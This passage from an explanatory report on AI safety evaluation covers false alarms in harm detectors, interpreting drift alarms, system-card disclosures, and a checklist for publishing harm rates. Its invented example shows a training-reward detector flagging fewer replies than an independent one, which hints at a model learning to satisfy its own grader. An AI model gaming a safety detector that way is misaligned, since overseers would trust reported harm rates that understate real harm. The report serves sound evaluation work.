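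False alarms are the other difficulty. With one classifier, Leong found that the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% when the harmless inputs came from a mixture of sources, such as code and creative writing, instead of the single source used for calibration. Operators therefore need to set the limit using traffic like their own. Checking too often with an ordinary statistical test also causes false alarms. When Li applied a test with a 5% error rate after every new observation, it raised an alarm on 75% of unchanged streams. Li's own method keeps a running total of evidence and limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often someone checks. It raised false alarms on two of 60 unchanged streams.

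Operators can best use an alarm to decide when to investigate. If the anchor scores have moved too, the operator should check the detector and its software. If they haven't, either the replies or the users' requests have changed, and people need to read a sample to judge whether the change is an improvement.

### What developers disclose

Developers' system cards already contain some of the information readers need to interpret a safety score. The two OpenAI cards described earlier, for example, warn that automated labels may lack precision and explain which tests ran without safeguards. Readers also need the grader's measured recall and false positive rate on the tested model's replies.

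Comparing scores between companies is harder still. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, reviewed 373 studies and found that organisations use different judges, test procedures, numbers of attempts and reporting conventions. They treat a system card as good evidence of the procedure a company says it followed, but not as independent evidence that one model is safer than another. They also cite Bean and colleagues' survey of 445 academic articles on benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Ulurmak and Kurban call for evaluations that lock the version of every component and fix the number of attempts in advance.

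A published harm rate should state:

- the harm policy and its version
- the version of the dialogue model, and whether filters were active
- the source and number of prompts, the share that is new, and the number of turns
- the number of replies per prompt, and whether one flagged reply counts against the whole prompt
- the detector's version, instructions and threshold, and how it treats borderline verdicts and unreadable outputs
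- whether this detector, or a close relative, affected training, prompt tuning or the choice of checkpoint
- the detector's recall and false positive rate on this model's replies, with the number of human labels, how many were on passed replies, and how well the labellers agreed
- the uncorrected rate, any corrected rate, the correction method and a confidence interval
- the previous model's rate with the same detector and prompts, and all four figures if the detector has changed

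For the invented pair of models above, the central part of such a report could be as short as this: "Detector 2 flagged 5.0% of the old model's replies and 4.0% of the new model's. Detector 1, which supplied the training reward, flagged 3.0% and 1.5%. In random samples of 1,000 replies per model, labellers found 41 harmful replies from the old model (95% interval 3.0% to 5.5%) and 29 from the new one (2.0% to 4.1%)." Readers could see from this that the 1.2-point difference between the two human estimates could be due to chance.
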